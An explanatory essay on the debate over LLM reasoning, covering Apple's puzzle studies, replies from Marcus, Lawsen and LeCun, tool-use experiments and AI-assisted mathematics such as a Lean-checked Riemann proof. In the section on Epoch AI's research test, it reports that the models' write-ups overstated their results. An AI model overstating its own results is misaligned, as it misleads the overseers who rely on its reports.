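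O4-mini was almost always right on most steps, but at 12 checkers and above it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting among repeated answers raised its success rate at 12 checkers only to 16%, since most of the votes on a hard step could be for the same wrong answer. Because each prompt left out the history, the model could not detect a mistake and recover. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at 15 checkers, though the two models mostly made errors on different steps.

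In most of its errors on this puzzle, o4-mini chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly, typically dropping one checker from a long row of identical letters. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker instead. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they did not try it.

They did get much further by having the models predict eight moves ahead and combining overlapping predictions. O4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each color, which take 323 moves. Both models ran at low reasoning effort. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, low enough for voting to work well.

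These results support Apple's claim that models execute long procedures unreliably. They are much weaker evidence that models don't understand the puzzles, since losing count of a row of identical letters has little to do with understanding the rules.

### Failure on short puzzles

River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's argument because its solutions are short. Claude was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first error came as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models saw few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

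Lawsen argues instead that such contrasts arise because Hanoi has a trivial rule for every move, while other planning puzzles require a search among several options. Apple replies that an 11-move River Crossing solution requires far less search than a 255-move Hanoi solution. But anyone who knows the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search at all, so this comparison does little to refute Lawsen's explanation. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a model may know the Hanoi rule only from seeing it so often.

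Apple prints part of Claude's attempt at the two-pair version, which takes only five crossings. Claude repeatedly rejects legal positions by claiming that an actor's own agent is missing when the agent is present. It then overlooks a real violation and declares the puzzle solved. Neither output limits nor the difficulty of producing a long list of moves can explain these errors.

Lawsen pointed out that the larger puzzles, those with six or more pairs, have no solution with a three-person boat. Apple had mistakenly tested such cases and marked the models wrong. The revised paper drops them, explaining that a larger boat alters the structure of the puzzle, but does not explicitly say that the cases were impossible. Apple maintains that its main finding still holds because the models already failed at three pairs.

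Not every model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases, and it had little difficulty with two-person boats, the kind Apple had used for two and three pairs. It did worst with four and especially five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves solve the puzzle.

With a four-person boat, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating that routine gets all 100 pairs across in 197 trips without separating anyone from their agent. Still, the result shows that the model could produce a long, correct list of moves when the pattern was simple enough.

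### Nine puzzles and newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models without tools on nine kinds of puzzle, graded by difficulty. All six models solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. At the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, but GPT-5 Pro, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed.

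The ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest model overall, passing about 80% of the tests. It solved logic problems up to level six, while most of the others failed from level three. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it failed at low levels on several other tasks. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved the easiest Sudoku level, and no model solved a harder one. Task-specific habits could explain such uneven results, but a single limit on reasoning could not.

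In this study, a "collapse" means an unfinished or unreadable answer, as opposed to a complete answer with a mistake. Collapses made up nearly half of Kimi K2's results and almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. Some models may therefore have stopped early or run out of tokens, so part of Lawsen's objection could still be right.

Utsho and colleagues propose that a system that reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while a pattern matcher should fail abruptly. This test doesn't work with Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each disk. Their own formula for the chance of success predicts a steep fall for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who understands the puzzle but gets one move in 150 wrong.

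## What still divides the two sides

### The argument of June 2025

After *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared in June 2025, the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe wrote on X that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" LLM reasoning. Marcus quoted the post in his "knockout blow" essay, and a large public argument followed. People were often answering different questions: whether the models reason, whether LLMs lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether they are useful.

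Apple's researchers mainly cared whether the models reason. Iman Mirzadeh, who worked on both papers, told Marcus in a private message that they weren't calling the models unintelligent for having limits, since people have limits too. They inferred that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent" because the models did no better when given a procedure they only had to follow.

Marcus pictures AGI as human adaptability combined with the reliability of a computer. He wrote that if models couldn't solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, their chances of reaching AGI "seem truly remote". But a model could reason well and still lack other abilities that AGI needs, and developers could perhaps build AGI by pairing an unreliable reasoner with reliable software.

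In a second essay, Marcus answered seven objections to "The Illusion of Thinking". One was that its findings were not new. Marcus agreed that researchers already knew models generalized poorly, but asked why anyone then saw them as the "royal road to AGI". He also rejected the claim that the models failed only because they ran out of room for their answers, and Apple's eight-disk results support him on that point.

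In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he was interested only in whether LLMs have useful applications once people understand their limits, and not in the road to AGI. He already found reasoning models useful, whether or not they could solve Tower of Hanoi, and more interesting still when combined with tools. Marcus replied that he could grant LLMs some usefulness and still criticize claims that AGI was imminent. The two barely disagree here, since Marcus's first essay had already predicted at least another decade of uses for LLMs in coding, brainstorming and writing.

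Many online commenters shared Willison's view. Others answered that investors had funded AI companies expecting much more than a useful tool, so a limit on the technology would still matter. A sharper criticism was that Apple had offered pattern matching as an explanation without testing it, for example by checking whether models do worst on the puzzles that are rarest in their training data.

### Whether writing a program counts as reasoning

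Shojaee and colleagues argue that tool use raises a model's score without improving its reasoning, much as software would raise a student's mark in a calculus exam. The comparison works best when a model passes the problem to an existing solver. In Lawsen's test, the models had to write the solver themselves, and a student who wrote a correct integration program during the exam would show a good grasp of calculus. But Marcus points out that code for Tower of Hanoi is freely available online, so the models may have remembered it.

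*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) used out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, which no model could have memorized. Each problem is based on a hidden, randomly generated formula with many terms. Each term has an on-off switch and three of twelve variables, which can be 0 or 1. A term equals 1 when its switch is on and all three of its variables are 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms equal 1.

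The model sees the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and has to name the three variables in the next term. A random guess is right one time in 220. Whatever the formula's length, the method is to work out the known terms for each example, remove their effect from the output, and find the three variables that fit what remains. The table shows how many answers were correct.

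| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors.

Small slips could produce the collapse seen without tools. In a typical example about half the switches are on, so with 255 known terms, a solver that uses all 32 examples has to evaluate roughly 4,100 terms. At an error rate of 0.1% per term, it would finish without a mistake about 2% of the time. With 15 known terms, it would have to evaluate only about 240 and would finish without a mistake about 79% of the time.

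Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from writing code or from running it. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code and left the working program and its output in the conversation. They then gave the models the next step without letting them run code. Both models got less than 1% of answers right, even with three chances to revise. Apple had found that supplying a procedure didn't help, and in this test the procedure was a working program that the model had written itself.

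Apple is right that models carry out long procedures badly on their own. But the frontier models turned an unfamiliar problem into a program that works at any length, and retrieving a stored answer can't explain that. Apple defines reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, which does not require doing every calculation unaided. By that definition, the reasoning seems to lie in writing the program, not in the clerical work of running it.

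Marcus answered in 2025 that LLMs can at best compensate for their weaknesses by writing Python code, and that "even this is not reliable". This was a reasonable complaint about the models of the time, but better models can overcome it, and on this one task they largely have. He can also take some credit, because a code interpreter is the kind of symbolic system he has long wanted neural networks to work with. A model that writes and runs its own programs is closer to his picture of AGI than one that makes 255 disk moves without help.

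### Problems that nobody had solved

In his June 2025 follow-up, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who called LLMs "decent solvers of already solved problems". He also cited LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark built to resist contamination, on which the models available then solved none of the hard problems. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test because they have no published solution to copy.

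On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open math problems. It had given its model about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9%. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

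One result was a method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects no direct practical use for it. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers could do new things with them.

Brute-force search could explain some successes, especially where one counterexample settles the question, but only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that, across the field, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

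The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

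The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov that solves a related problem about functions. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the fact that a function can reach zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", a construction from number theory. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

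This is hard to describe as copying a solution. A skeptic can still say that Claude recombined known techniques and so stayed inside what Marcus called the training space. But if that space is large enough to contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being confined to it is much less of a handicap than Marcus suggested.

### How much help the models had

Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results each took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Leech and colleagues note that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used on earlier problems. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's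 guidance, though the Riemann proof shows more about how difficult a problem it can help solve.

The Riemann proof also depended on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proof is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs.

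By LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a model that wrote 17 million lines with one uncorrected mistake per million would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of producing a flawless proof. With Lean, the model can find a bad line and replace it, so errors no longer accumulate in the way LeCun described. This supports Kambhampati's case for pairing LLMs with an outside checker. Lean can fill in routine steps and reject bad ones, but it doesn't come up with the ideas behind a proof.

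Other critics object that hardly anyone can read these proofs. Alpöge first said that the written version of his proof was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted that the figure was a joke and that the paper was about 60,000 pages long. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". DeMillo and Lipton see a proof as part of a social process in which mathematicians read, criticize and absorb an argument, and they fear that too many unreadable manuscripts will use up the attention this requires.

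The concern about unclear proofs is serious, but it is about what people gain from a proof. A mathematician who found a correct argument and explained it terribly would still have reasoned.

### Work that is harder to check

Results outside mathematics are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still fell short.

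In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's test fits neither category neatly, because researchers can measure how much a training method helps, but each measurement requires an experiment. Lean, by contrast, can check a proof step with very little computation. Developers can use automatic checks to reward correct answers during training, which may explain part of the gap in performance.

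Failing Epoch's test is weak evidence that a model can't reason, since many capable researchers would also fail to match a new method within a limited budget. The models' write-ups are more concerning because they overstated the results. In mathematics, a proof checker would have exposed a false claim of success, but in open-ended research somebody has to notice it.

### What Marcus says now

A week before the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the AI boom was collapsing. Most of the essay is about the cost of training and running models, weak profits, and falling share prices. He repeated his warnings that LLMs are unreliable, added that they still follow instructions poorly, and conceded that some future AI may be better. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. The essay hardly discusses whether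 models reason, and a fall in Nvidia's share price is not evidence either way.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that current AI could have found it alone. He stressed the role of Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

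That prediction has held up well. His comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is less convincing. Deep Blue only played chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use for writing and programming. Marcus also hadn't heard of any new techniques in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" in the setting that led to it.

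Marcus still claims that LLMs are unreliable and that AGI has not arrived, but he has narrowed his claim about unfamiliar problems without saying so. In June 2025 he wrote that models were great on familiar problems with no wrinkles and that "on anything else they are suspect". In November 2026 he put the main boundary between problems whose answers a program can check and problems whose answers it can't. This position is easier to defend, but by taking it he concedes that models can solve some very unfamiliar problems.

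### What LeCun says now

LeCun still considers LLMs a dead end, according to a July report (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He now has a commercial stake in the argument, because he has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models.

In Seoul on October 12, Yann LeCun accepted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he said that robots still struggle with many household chores that ten-year-olds can do without training. Another report of the event, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), adds his example of driving, which a teenager can learn in a few hours. He said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

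"Predictable" is an odd description of a proof that mathematicians had sought for 150 years. LeCun's praise for LLMs in mathematics is also hard to reconcile with his argument about accumulating errors, which implies that LLMs should fail on this kind of long proof. He could reply that a model working with Lean is no longer a pure LLM, but most of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof.

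The Riemann proof did not change LeCun's mind about the physical world. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive would be a strange kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). This is a fair reply to Wang, and it fits what LeCun has long said about world models. But it doesn't show that LLMs can't reason, since a person can be good at mathematics without being able to drive.
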